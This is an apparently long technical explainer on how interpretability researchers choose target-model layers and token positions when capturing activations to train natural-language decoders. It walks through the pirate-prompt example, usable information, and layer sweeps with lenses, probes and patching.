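# Choosing the layer and token position when capturing activations for natural-language supervision

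## What an activation question-answer dataset contains

When a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to predict the next word. People cannot read these numbers directly, so some interpretability researchers train a second language model, the decoder, to take activations from the model under study, the target model, and answer questions about them in ordinary English. For example, researchers might ask the decoder what tone the target model is about to take, whether the sentence it has just processed is true, or which word its developers trained it never to say.

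A decoder learns from a dataset in which each example pairs activations with a question and an answer. Whoever builds the dataset chooses the activations from many candidates, only some of which contain the information needed for the answer. You can't tell by reading an example whether its activations contain that information.

The simplest method, untrained patching, copies an activation from one run of a model into another run whose prompt is designed to make the model put the activation into words. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) used this method. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024; later at the ICLR 2026 conference) instead trained a decoder on question-answer pairs. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025; later at the ICML 2026 conference) extended that training to a mixture of tasks and called the resulting decoders activation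 oracles. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) used no questions. One model describes an activation in free text, another reconstructs the activation from the description, and both train on how closely the reconstruction matches the original.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The prompt "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?" is about twelve tokens. A chat model's software also adds marker tokens around each message to show where a turn starts and who is speaking. These markers occupy positions and have activations like any other token.

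Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer begins by looking up a vector for each token. In Qwen3-8B, an open model that turns up repeatedly in this line of work, the vector is 4,096 numbers long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 36 in the case of Qwen3-8B. A layer does not overwrite the vector at a position. It computes something and adds the result, so that each position carries a running total up through the stack, and that running total is the residual stream. In the notation of Ghandeharioun and colleagues, $h_i^\ell$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, and a standard layer does this:

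$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $m$ is the contribution of a small feed-forward network, which processes each position separately, and $a$ is the contribution of attention, the only part of the layer that moves information between positions.

Attention in these models is causal, so each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. In the pirate prompt, the vector at "Imagine" is identical at every layer whether the sentence goes on to mention a pirate or a nurse. The vector at "pirate" is the first that can contain information about the persona. The vector at "sky", six tokens later, may also contain it, but only if attention in some layer carried it there.

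### One training example

Pan and colleagues use the pirate prompt to explain their dataset. They run it through the target model, capture activations, and pair them with the question "How will the assistant speak?" and the answer "Like a pirate". The prompt, activations, question and answer are the four parts of the example.

| Part | In the example | Available to the writer of the answer | Available to the decoder |
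|---|---|---|---|
| Text | "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?" | yes | no |
| Activations | vectors from the target model's run on that text | no | yes |
| Question | "How will the assistant speak?" | yes | yes |
| Answer | "Like a pirate" | writes it | during training, as the target |

In LatentQA, OpenAI's language model o1-preview writes each answer from the text of the prompt, while the decoder must answer the same question from the activations. A decoder is needed because no one can read the answers directly from the activations. The labels are therefore true of the text and only presumed true of the activations, which Pan and colleagues acknowledge in the abstract of the conference version by calling the dataset "pseudo-labeled".

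Activation oracles use the same arrangement with two more sources of labels, and all three kinds of label are facts about text. For questions about system prompts (the standing instructions a developer puts before a conversation), Karvonen and colleagues reuse the LatentQA data. Anthropic, where several of the paper's authors work, says in its summary of the method that the answers come from a model with access to the target model's system prompt. For yes/no questions, the labels come from seven existing classification datasets, such as one of sentiment in film reviews. The third task is to predict the tokens just before or just after the captured stretch. The label is the neighbouring text, so it needs no annotation, and this task supplies 600,000 of the roughly one million training examples.

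Even natural language autoencoders start out this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that training from scratch was unstable, so they first had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise snippets of text and taught the describing model to produce each summary from the activation at the snippet's last token. The reconstruction objective, which needs no written answers, takes over afterwards. They say they wanted such an objective to avoid depending on text, since supervised methods can train only where researchers can establish what an activation encodes, which limits the training data to a narrow range.

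The answer and the activation come from separate procedures, and nothing in the construction of the dataset ensures that the activation contains the information the answer requires. If the pirate question and its answer are paired with the activation from "Imagine" alone, the question is still sensible and the answer is still correct about the prompt. But the nurse prompt would have given the same vector, so no reader could recover "pirate" from it.

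That case is extreme and easy to avoid. The more common worry is a question about a detail that appeared earlier in the text but that the target model had no particular reason to carry forward. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, think LatentQA has many questions about such details. A typical LatentQA example gives the target model a complicated prompt and then asks a specific question about it. They think the answer is often hard to retrieve from the activations, so training may reward guessing. They present this as a judgement about the dataset rather than a count of bad examples.

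The questions in their own dataset are written differently. They take a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that the target model writes before its final answer, and give it to another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet splits the reasoning into an earlier and a later part and writes a question about the later part. They instruct it to make the question hard to answer from the words of the earlier part but plausibly answerable from that part's activations. The question is then at least about something the target model may be working towards, rather than a detail of what a user typed. But Sonnet has no access to the activations either, so it can only estimate from the text whether a question is "plausibly answerable".

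### How the activations reach the decoder

The decoder is usually a copy of the target model, so it takes tokens as input rather than vectors. To supply the captured vectors, the software puts placeholder tokens in the decoder's prompt and alters the vectors at their positions. For three vectors from layer 18, an activation oracle's prompt contains the words "Layer 18:", then three question marks as placeholders, then the question in plain English. The decoder processes this as ordinary text until an early layer, called the write layer, where the software modifies the residual stream at each placeholder, using the first captured vector for the first placeholder and so on. The decoder then runs normally. Because the question comes after the placeholders, the decoder's causal attention can carry the inserted information forward to where the answer begins.

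LatentQA replaces the placeholder's vector outright. Karvonen and colleagues add to it, after rescaling:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \cdot \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The injection step rescales the captured vector $v_i$ to the length of $h_i$, the vector already at the placeholder, and adds the two. Rescaling lets one decoder accept vectors of very different sizes from different layers. It also discards the captured vector's original length, so the decoder would never receive a fact that the target model encoded only in that length. A natural language autoencoder intervenes even earlier, replacing a special token's initial embedding with a normalised vector before the first layer.

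What happens next is ordinary fine-tuning. The decoder assigns a probability to each token of the written answer, given the question $q$, the captured vectors $v$ and the answer tokens before it, and training adjusts the decoder's weights to lower the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid q, v, a_{<t})$$

The target model does not change during training. In Karvonen and colleagues' open-model versions, the trainable weights are in an adapter, a small set of parameters added to the original model. They switch the adapter off to compute the target's activations and on to train the decoder, so they don't have to store any vectors. The whole training run on Qwen3-8B took about ten hours on one GPU.

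The loss measures only whether the decoder's output agrees with the written answer, not how the decoder arrived at it. Suppose a dataset has a hundred personas in equal numbers, always with the question "How will the assistant speak?", and every activation was captured at "Imagine". The decoder then minimizes its loss by giving each persona a probability of 1%. When someone uses it, it will still name a persona, because it was trained only to name personas. Real datasets are less even. If a fifth of the personas are pirates, "like a pirate" is right a fifth of the time without any reading of activations, and the training loss falls as the decoder learns that frequency. None of these answers is recoverable, meaning that no reader could infer them from the captured activations better than from the question alone.

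### The capture point

The capture point is the full specification of which activations go into an example, and it comes down to four choices:

- the read layer, meaning the target model's layer (or layers) from which the vectors come;
- the token positions;
- the number of vectors the decoder receives;
- the pooling, if any, which merges several vectors into one.

To compare across models, researchers often give the read layer's depth as a percentage of the total number of layers, so layer 18 of 36 is at 50%. Karvonen and colleagues number layers from zero, so their layer 1 is the model's second layer. Someone who counts from one and uses the same layer number will capture activations one layer earlier.

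The pirate prompt has about twelve tokens, so a 36-layer model produces more than 400 activation vectors for it. Capturing one layer across the whole prompt gives about twelve vectors, including the one at the word "pirate", so a decoder may only read that word back. Capturing that layer only at "What color is the sky?" gives six vectors, all after the persona. LatentQA contains both kinds of capture.

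Without pooling, the number of vectors is the number of layers times the number of positions, so it isn't a separate decision. With pooling, the number of vectors can differ from that product. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) show by how much in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They trained four variants of a natural language autoencoder on the same target model, Qwen3-8B, each with a different capture point.

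| Variant | Read layers | Positions | Vectors supplied | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24 | one | 1 | none |
| Multilayer | 8 to 35 | one | 28 | none |
| Attention pooling | 8 to 35 at the chosen position, 24 at earlier ones | the chosen one and all before it | 29 | earlier positions merged into one vector by learned weights |
| Multiscale | 8 to 35 | a window of 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 | 28 | plain average over the window, layer by layer |

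The baseline supplies a single vector. The multilayer and multiscale variants both supply 28 vectors from layers 8 to 35, but the multilayer variant takes them all from one position, while the multiscale variant may average each one over up to 256 positions, drawing on as many as 28 × 256 = 7,168 vectors. Because datasets with the same layers and number of vectors can differ this much, their documentation ought to state all four choices.

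Changing the layer or token positions leaves the questions and answers as they were. Someone with a million finished pairs can recapture the activations at another layer, or from a shorter stretch of text, by running the target model again, without paying for new labels. But the new activations may not support an answer that the old ones supported, and the file of questions and answers will be identical whether they do or not.

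## Which answers a given token position can hold

How a transformer works determines much of what a token position can hold, so a dataset builder can rule out some capture points before running anything. Here, a reader is anything that takes captured activations and a question and returns an answer, such as a fine-tuned decoder, a probe (a small classifier trained to predict one label), or a hypothetical machine with unlimited computing power. An answer is recoverable if at least one reader can infer it better with the activations than without them.

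### The best achievable accuracy

Fix one question, and let $p(y \mid a)$ be the probability that the correct answer is $y$ when the captured activation is $a$. The best a reader can do is to give the most probable answer for each activation, so the highest accuracy open to any reader is

$$\text{best accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_{a}\left[\max_{y}\, p(y \mid a)\right]$$

The score is the probability of each activation's most likely answer, averaged over the activations in the dataset. A reader with only the question gives the same answer every time and scores $\max_y p(y)$.

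Suppose the question is whether a reply will be formal or casual. Half the activations come from prompts where 90% of replies are formal, and half from prompts where 30% are, so 60% of all replies are formal. The best reader answers "formal" for the first half and "casual" for the second, and is right $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 80\%$ of the time. With the question alone, it would always answer "formal" and be right 60% of the time.

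Accuracy can miss information about rare answers. If the model refuses 5% of requests, and the activations can be used to identify a tenth of all requests as having a 40% chance of refusal, "no refusal" is still the best guess for every request and accuracy stays at 95%. But a reader that states probabilities has a much lower loss with the activations than without them, so loss is a better measure than accuracy for rare answers.

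### What depth can add

Each layer works only on the output of the layer below, so with fixed weights the activations of a prefix (the text up to some point) depend on nothing but its tokens. Information theory has a theorem for this case, the data processing inequality: for any function $t$,

$$I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

so processing $X$ cannot increase its information about $Y$. Taken together, the activations of a prefix at layer 30 therefore contain no more information about the input than those at layer 3, or than the tokens themselves. If the text gives no clue to the user's age, neither does any layer. Knowledge stored in the weights is no exception. The weights are the same for every input, so once the input names the Space Needle, "Seattle" is already settled as far as this accounting goes, even if the model needs twenty layers to get there.

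A single position can gain information because attention brings it in from earlier positions. The inequality still holds, since that information was already in the prefix.

In principle, the vector at the last token identifies the whole prompt, so a reader with unlimited computing power could use it to answer any question that the prompt settles. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in a standard transformer with randomly initialised weights, two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token, and that ordinary training preserves this. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same vector.

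The unlimited reader is therefore a poor guide to practice. Nikolaou and colleagues' method for recovering prompts needs the vectors at every position of a layer, and it tries candidate tokens at each position in turn until one matches. They leave efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work. A decoder that answers in a single pass is much weaker than both the unlimited reader and this search method.

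Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a definition that takes the reader's limits into account. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the family of readers under consideration, for instance all linear probes. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average loss that any reader in the family achieves with access to $X$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ is the lowest without it. The usable information is the difference:

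$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

If the family of readers is unlimited, usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information. If the family is limited, processing can increase usable information, which Xu and colleagues illustrate with encryption. An encrypted message contains everything the plain text does, but a reader that can't break the cipher gets almost nothing from it. Decrypting the message adds a great deal of usable information without adding any information in the ordinary sense. A transformer's layers can similarly convert the tokens into a form from which a simple reader can extract the answer.

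Decoder training minimises the loss in this definition, so a builder can estimate usable information by training one decoder with activations and one without, then comparing their losses on held-out examples.

Different decoding methods recover different amounts of information from similar vectors. Pan and colleagues gave their decoder activations from text that mentioned an entity, then asked it for facts about that entity. It named a country's currency 86.9% of the time, against 17.7% for a linear probe. But for an athlete's playing position, the decoder scored 65.2% and the probe 75.9%. The probe figures come from an earlier paper, so the comparison is rough. The decoder can also draw on knowledge in its own weights, which has little to do with the target model's computation. If the vector encodes only "Italy", the decoder can still supply "euro". *Before the Choice* (2026) makes a related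 point about models that seem to represent future options. The signal may come from what the model encodes about its environment, from a computation it carried out on the spot, from a decoder that learned to reconstruct the property, or from more than one of these.

### The pirate prompt, position by position

This example reuses the prompt "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?" and the hundred equally common personas, with the question "How will the assistant speak?"

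| Capture at | Text the vector can reflect | Can a reader name the persona? |
|---|---|---|
| "Imagine", "you", "are" | the opening words, the same in every prompt | no, 1% by guessing |
| "a" | the opening and the article | barely |
| "pirate" | everything up to the persona | yes, from the lowest layer on |
| the full stop and "What color is the sky?" | the whole prompt so far | only as far as attention carried it there in usable form |

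Nothing before "pirate" reveals the persona, except that the article narrows the options slightly. If twenty of the hundred personas take "an" (an actor, an astronaut), a reader at the article has eighty personas to choose from after "a" and twenty after "an". The formula gives $0.8 \times \tfrac{1}{80} + 0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{20} = 2\%$, twice the accuracy of guessing. The persona is therefore recoverable there by the definition, but the accuracy is too low for the position to be worth training a decoder on.

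The architecture guarantees very little about what the vectors after "pirate" hold. The target model will need the persona when it starts to reply, but it can then attend directly to the word "pirate", so the vector at "sky" doesn't have to hold a usable copy.

A test by Pan and colleagues suggests that later tokens often do hold answers about earlier text. A hidden system prompt assigned one of 25 personas, and the decoder received activations only from the user's messages. With 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 models as both target and decoder, the decoder identified the persona in 100% of cases on an easy list and 92% on a list of scientists. With 1-billion-parameter models, it did so in 30% and 12%. All four numbers are inflated because the procedure allowed another dialogue after a wrong guess. Still, the large gap between model sizes means that a position that works for one target model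 may not work for a smaller one. Because the decoder shrank along with the target, the test doesn't show whether the small target failed to carry the persona forward or the small decoder failed to read it.

### Answers about a sampled reply

The answer to "Will the reply contain the word 'matey'?" can depend on chance, because chat models usually sample, drawing each token at random according to the probabilities they compute. The activations of the pirate prompt are the same whatever the reply, because the model computes them before the first draw. If 70% of the replies contain "matey", the best decoder answers "yes" every time and is right 70% of the time. Changing the layer or prompt positions, or using a larger decoder, can't raise that figure, since the remaining uncertainty comes from draws that haven't happened yet.

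Each prompt has its own accuracy ceiling, and the ceiling for a dataset is the average across its prompts. If half the prompts determine the answer completely and the other half allow at most 70% accuracy, the dataset's ceiling is 85%. A decoder that scores 83% would then be close to the best possible, though its score looks mediocre compared with 100%.

The builder can instead ask about the probability of an outcome, such as "How likely is the reply to contain 'matey'?" The prompt and the sampling settings fix that probability, so there is no ceiling on accuracy in principle, although the builder has to sample several replies per prompt to estimate the label. He and Jiralerspong (2026), in *Context-Answer Metamodels*, show that the prompt's activations contain quite a lot of information about the distribution of replies. They sampled four replies to each of 500,000 prompts from Qwen3.5-9B,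 averaged the activations over each reply, and trained small networks to predict these averages from the prompt's activations. A network given only the last prompt token's activations explained 84% of the variation between prompts in the mean over replies, and one given all prompt tokens explained 88%. Another of their models predicted which prompts would produce more varied replies, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between predicted and observed spread. These models predicted activations rather than answers in English, so the results are indirect support for training a decoder on such questions.

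The other option is to remove the randomness. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) did this by having models always pick the most probable next token. The prompt then determines the reply, so a probe could in principle predict the reply's properties with 100% accuracy. Small probes on the prompt's activations did better than chance at predicting properties such as the reply's length, which animal would appear in a story and which option the model would choose after reasoning. These results don't carry over directly to a dataset of sampled replies, where the highest possible accuracy on the same question may be much lower.

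Capturing later also helps, because each sampled token becomes input for the positions after it. Once the model has written "matey", the answer can be inferred from the text that later positions receive as input.

### Sorting answers by when they become fixed

For each question in a dataset, it helps to identify the token at which the answer is determined. An activation captured before that token can support at most a prediction of the answer.

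| The answer describes | Example | Earliest sensible position |
|---|---|---|
| a token already read | Which persona does the prompt name? | that token |
| a whole passage | Is this review favourable? | the last token of the passage |
| a fact recalled about an entity | Which city is the Space Needle in? | the last token of the entity's name |
| a plan for coming text | What sound will the next line end on? | the token that completes the constraint, here the last word of the line before |
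| the finished reply | Did the assistant refuse? | the last token of the reply; for a forecast, the last token of the prompt |

These are the earliest positions worth trying, but a decoder may still fail at them. Choosing among later positions requires further rules and tests.

Activations used to predict a property of a whole passage, such as a review's sentiment, have to be captured at the end of the passage. In the review "slow, overlong and somehow wonderful", the activation at "overlong" reflects the criticism but cannot tell a reader that "wonderful" comes later. Labeling whole passages and capturing at random positions inside them will pair many activations with labels that depend on later text.

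Within a reply, the answer isn't always easier for a given reader to recover at a later position. Dong and colleagues applied their probes at points along the reply, stopping before the word that revealed the answer. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret the dip as a phase in which the model attends to local wording. But they had trained the probes on prompt activations and reused them unchanged on the reply, so the dip may partly reflect a change in how the model encodes the property. The dip can't mean that the sequence as a whole had lost the answer, because each new token adds to the earlier text without removing any of it.

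### Facts about an entity

The table's entry for entities is based on *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022). They ran GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on 1,000 statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". In a second run, they added noise to the tokens of the entity's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored a single vector from the clean run. Restoring the vector at the last token of the name, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. They had expected strong effects just before the prediction, but the early site at the end of the name was a new finding.

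This shows where a vector matters to the model's output, which may differ from where a reader can find the fact. Geva, Bastings and colleagues came closer to measuring the latter in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). For each of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J (6 billion parameters), they took about 1,200 queries that the model answered correctly and converted the vector at each of several positions into its 50 highest-scoring vocabulary tokens. Then they counted how many of the 50 occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the entity, leaving out common words. At the last token of the entity's name, the share rose with depth to nearly 50%, well above the share at the first token of the name, the token after the name and the end of the query. Before any layer, the best of the name's token embeddings averaged 19.3% in GPT-2 XL and 28.6% in GPT-J.

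That rise is an example of usable information growing. The input contained the full name from the start, and the layers turned it into a form that a very simple reader could use. For "Iron Man", the favoured tokens included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". But the measure counts associated words, so it doesn't show that the vector contains the answer to any particular question about Iron Man.

The last token of the name matters because, in a model with causal attention, it is the first position with access to the whole name. Later work has mostly kept this position but revised the mechanism. In the GPT models, feed-forward networks contributed most at this position. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in Qwen-based models, the early attention layers contribute more there than the feed-forward networks do. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion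 Language Models* (2026) repeated the tracing experiment on four models that generate by filling in masked tokens. It also found an early site at the last token of the name, where the feed-forward networks carried most of the effect. Such models generally let each position attend in both directions, so access to the whole name can't fully explain the last token's role in them.

### Plans for coming text

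A single vector can hold some information about tokens beyond the next one. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) took one vector from GPT-J, inserted it into an unrelated context of ten trained vectors, and compared the continuation with what GPT-J had predicted in the original text. At the best layer, 14 of 28, the token after next matched more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before, and about 25% for linear models applied to the same vectors.

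The 48% accuracy was measured on 1,000 positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. The trained context also received the actual next token along with the vector, while the linear readers had only the vector. Accuracy was 26% when GPT-J's confidence in its next token was below 30%, and 95% when it was above 90%. Pal and colleagues tested no further than four tokens ahead.

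In ordinary text, the activation at a token position can be used to predict only a short way ahead. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained linear probes on large Qwen, Gemma and Llama models to predict tokens at increasing distances. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than a baseline that uses only token frequency. Questions about text a sentence ahead are therefore a poor default, at least for simple readers such as linear probes.

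Rhyming couplets are different, because the first line constrains the end of the second. The rhyme word came eight tokens after the line break on average, but probes at the line break predicted it far better than probes on ordinary text predicted the token eight positions ahead. They also did better than probes at the tokens just after the break, so capturing a little later here recovers less information about the rhyme. The advantage of the line break over the next token was clear in every Gemma-3 model, growing from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. For Qwen3 and Llama-3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, it was indistinguishable from zero.

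A probe at the last word of the first line can predict "night" just because it rhymes with "fright", so a correct prediction doesn't show that the model has already chosen the word. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) separates planning, where the model chooses the end word early and writes towards it, from improvisation, where the rhyme sound is settled early but the model chooses the word only when it reaches the end of the line.

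Ma and Rui tested which position models rely on by replacing vectors with ones from a prompt with a different rhyme. Doing this at the line break redirected up to 63% of Gemma-3-27B's completions but almost none from Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. Those two models kept using the last word of the first line. The test used only five pairs of prompts, but *What's the plan?* (2026) found similar results across 23 open models by adding a vector that pushes towards a chosen rhyme. Adding the vector at the last word worked in every model, while adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

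A model may choose its end word early without fitting the words in between to it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), pushing Qwen-3 models of 8 to 14 billion parameters towards a new rhyme changed the word they ended on, but the text leading up to it suited the new word no better than before. For these models, an activation from the end of the first line can reasonably be paired with the question "What sound will the line end on?", but probably not with "How will the line lead up to its last word?"

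## Finding where information is readable with patching and probes

After finding the earliest useful token position, a builder still has to choose a layer. One way is to run a layer sweep, which repeats the same test on activations from different layers and compares the scores. Sweeps with trained decoders require at least one training run, so it makes sense to start with readers that need less compute. Three kinds are common: a language model that receives the activation by patching and has not been trained to read activations, a "lens" that converts the activation into vocabulary tokens, and a linear probe.

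A sweep across layers can show that a layer is usable much more easily than it can rule one out. If a reader clearly beats guessing at some layer, the answer is recoverable there, but if it fails, another reader might still succeed on the same vectors.

### One patch, step by step

Ghandeharioun and colleagues describe a patch as two runs. One supplies a vector and the other reads it.

| | Run that supplies the vector | Run that reads it |
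|---|---|---|
| Prompt | $S$, any text | $T$, a text designed to draw out the answer |
| Position | $i$, the token of interest | $i^*$, usually a placeholder such as "x" |
| Model | $M$ | $M^*$, often the same model |
| Layer | $\ell$, the read layer | $\ell^*$, the write layer |

Their paper calls $M^*$ the target model. In LatentQA and in work on activation oracles, the target model is $M$.

An optional mapping $f$ converts the vector on its way from one run to the other. It matters mainly when the two models differ, since their vectors may have different lengths or encode things differently. The patch itself is a single replacement:

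$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell})$$

Suppose a builder wants to know whether GPT-J's vector at "States", in a sentence about the United States, is enough to name the country's largest city. With layer 8 as the read layer and layer 4 as the write layer, the procedure is:

1. Run GPT-J on the sentence and copy the vector at "States" after layer 8.
2. Apply $f$. With GPT-J on both sides, $f$ can leave the vector unchanged.
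3. Start a second run on the prompt "The largest city in x" and let it proceed normally through layer 4.
4. Overwrite the vector at "x" with the copied one.
5. Let the remaining layers run, generate up to 20 tokens, and check whether they include "New York City".

The second run gets information from the original sentence only through the copied vector, so it can't pick up the answer from another word there. But GPT-J, like a trained decoder, can add knowledge from its own weights, so Ghandeharioun and colleagues claim only that the rest of the model can get the answer from the vector, not that the vector stores the whole answer.

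### Reading the next token

A lens is simpler than a patch because it needs no second prompt. The logit lens, introduced in 2020 by a writer known as nostalgebraist, treats a middle layer's vector as if it were the last layer's:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h^{\ell}) = \text{LayerNorm}(h^{\ell})\,W_U$$

The unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the model's final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and LayerNorm rescales the vector just before that. Applying both to the vector at layer $\ell$ ranks the tokens as if the model had made its prediction at that layer.

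This works reasonably well on GPT-2 and badly on several other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, show a passage on which the logit lens produced nothing interpretable from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token was often just the input token in more than half the layers. Their tuned lens adds a trained correction for each layer:

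$$\text{TunedLens}_{\ell}(h^{\ell}) = \text{LogitLens}(A_{\ell}h^{\ell} + b_{\ell})$$

The tuned lens uses a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$, trained so that its output matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. On the GPT-Neo passage, the tuned lens gave sensible predictions well before layer 21. A sweep with the logit lens alone would have placed the first useful layer far too late in the model.

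Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared both kinds of lens with a patch. Their prompt lists random tokens, each followed by an arrow and the same token again, to encourage the model to repeat whatever is at the last position. They patched each vector into the layer it came from and checked whether the most likely token matched the model's original prediction. They tested this on 2,000 text samples and four models of 6 to 13 billion parameters. From layer 10 upwards, the patch was more accurate than both lenses in every model, with a gain of up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. Below layer 10, all three methods did worse, and the tuned lens was slightly ahead. Layer 10 is 25% of the way through LLaMA2 13B's 40 layers and 36% of the way through GPT-J's 28.

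They fitted their version of the tuned lens by linear regression to the final layer's vector. This is a weaker method than the original by Belrose and colleagues, which trains on the final prediction, so some of the gap may come from the fitting. The patch also has an advantage because all the layers above the write layer process the vector further, while a lens applies only one or two matrices. This makes the patch the more relevant test for someone planning to train a decoder, because a decoder also has many layers to process its input.

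Next-token readings are hard to use for other questions, though. At the word "sky" in the pirate prompt, a lens may predict a question mark, which doesn't show whether the vector contains the persona.

### Attributes of an entity

A second experiment by Ghandeharioun and colleagues is closer to a question-answer dataset. They collected facts such as a country's currency or a company's chief executive, keeping only those that GPT-J completed correctly within 20 tokens. For each fact, they took Wikipedia sentences that mention the entity and captured the vector at the last token of its name. They then tried to recover the fact from every layer in two ways, by patching the vector into a prompt like "The largest city in x" and by training a separate linear probe for each layer.

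The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the twelve tasks. Each cell shows the mean over all read layers, followed by the standard deviation.

| Fact to recover | Linear probe | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Phase of a substance | 73.8 ± 3.7 | 91.9 ± 1.7 |
| Outside colour of a fruit | 35.5 ± 3.1 | 71.0 ± 13.3 |
| Chief executive of a company | 5.0 ± 2.6 | 47.8 ± 13.9 |
| Broader category of an object | 65.6 ± 10.5 | 54.8 ± 11.3 |
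| Playing position of an athlete | 75.9 ± 9.1 | 72.2 ± 7.2 |
| Constellation of a star | 17.5 ± 5.3 | 18.4 ± 5.1 |

The patch was significantly better than the probe on six of the twelve tasks and significantly worse on one, identifying an object's category. The results by layer are more useful to a dataset builder than these averages. The patch consistently beat the probe in early layers and did as well or better in middle layers. It did worse almost exclusively in late layers, where its accuracy declined.

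Ghandeharioun and colleagues think late vectors shift towards predicting the next token, which makes an attribute harder for the model's own computation to access. They think the attribute may still be there, and it clearly was where the probe did better in late layers. Someone who ran only the patch could easily mistake the decline for a loss of information.

The patch counted as correct if the answer appeared at any write layer, so it had as many attempts per captured vector as GPT-J has layers. This can raise its score above what any single reader would achieve, because choosing the right attempt requires knowing the answer. The effect hardly matters for chief executives, whose names are hard to guess by chance. But substances have only a few phases, so a model that outputs "liquid" at one write layer and "solid" at another will often be counted as correct. The extra attempts may partly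 explain the 91.9% score and why it barely changes across layers.

The probe had too few examples. Six of the twelve tasks had fewer than 40 datapoints, and each round set aside a third of them for testing. A probe also can't produce an answer that is missing from its training set. In additional results, the probe scored 0% on capital cities and the patch scored 61.6%, probably because nearly every country has a different capital, so the right label for a held-out country never appeared in training.

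### How a name comes together in the first layers

Questions about entities also need a layer high enough for the last token of a name to reflect the whole name. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested this with a prompt that gives three examples of a name followed by a short description ("Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor") and ends in "x". They patched in the vector from the last token of an entity's name and let the model write a description. For "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B, which has 40 layers, the descriptions changed as follows.

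| Layer | Description generated from the vector at "Wales" |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | a country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | a country in Europe |
| 4 | a title held by female sovereigns or queens consort |
| 5 | the title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales |
| 6 | Diana, first wife of Prince Charles |

In the lowest layers, the vector contains little readable information besides the word "Wales". Attention then adds information from more of the preceding words in later layers. In Pythia 12B, the vector for "Alexander the Great" was read first as Great Britain, then as the Great Depression, and at layer 5 as the Greek ruler.

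To test this on many names, they compared generated descriptions with Wikipedia's for 200 of the most popular and 200 of the least popular entities in a question-answering dataset. In Vicuna, similarity rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell. The least popular entities scored much lower at every layer. A builder who captured Vicuna's activations at layer 2 would often pair questions about Diana with a vector that this reader decodes as a country.

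The drop after layer 5 is probably an artifact of the test. For "Paris Hilton", the descriptions changed from a type of pasta to Hilton hotels and then, at layers 5 and 6, to the socialite. At layer 7 the output became "Placeholder for a variable or concept". The experiment wrote each vector into the same layer it came from, so a layer-7 vector replaced the placeholder "x" only from layer 7 up. In the layers below, that position still had the ordinary vector for "x", and every newly generated token could attend to it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination. It gets worse as the write layer rises, so it can be mistaken for a loss of information about the entity in the target model's later layers.

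### States of objects and unstated concepts

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) developed a similar patching method, *SelfIE*, at about the same time and applied it to LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, which has 80 layers. They always copy the vector into five consecutive placeholders at layer 3 and ask the model to summarise the "message".

They tested it on descriptions of a text-based game, in which objects change state as a player acts. The reader received the vector from the last mention of an object and chose between a true state and a false one. Accuracy was between 60% and 80%, similar to linear probes trained on 100 examples, and was higher at later read layers. Random guessing would score 50%, so the lower end of the range is only a modest improvement.

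Attribute extraction in GPT-J declined in late layers, whereas accuracy here kept rising. It isn't clear why, but several differences might contribute. The models differ, and the game's states change within the text while a country's currency doesn't. The question also names both options, so the reader only has to tell them apart. Writing at layer 3 also allows almost no placeholder contamination.

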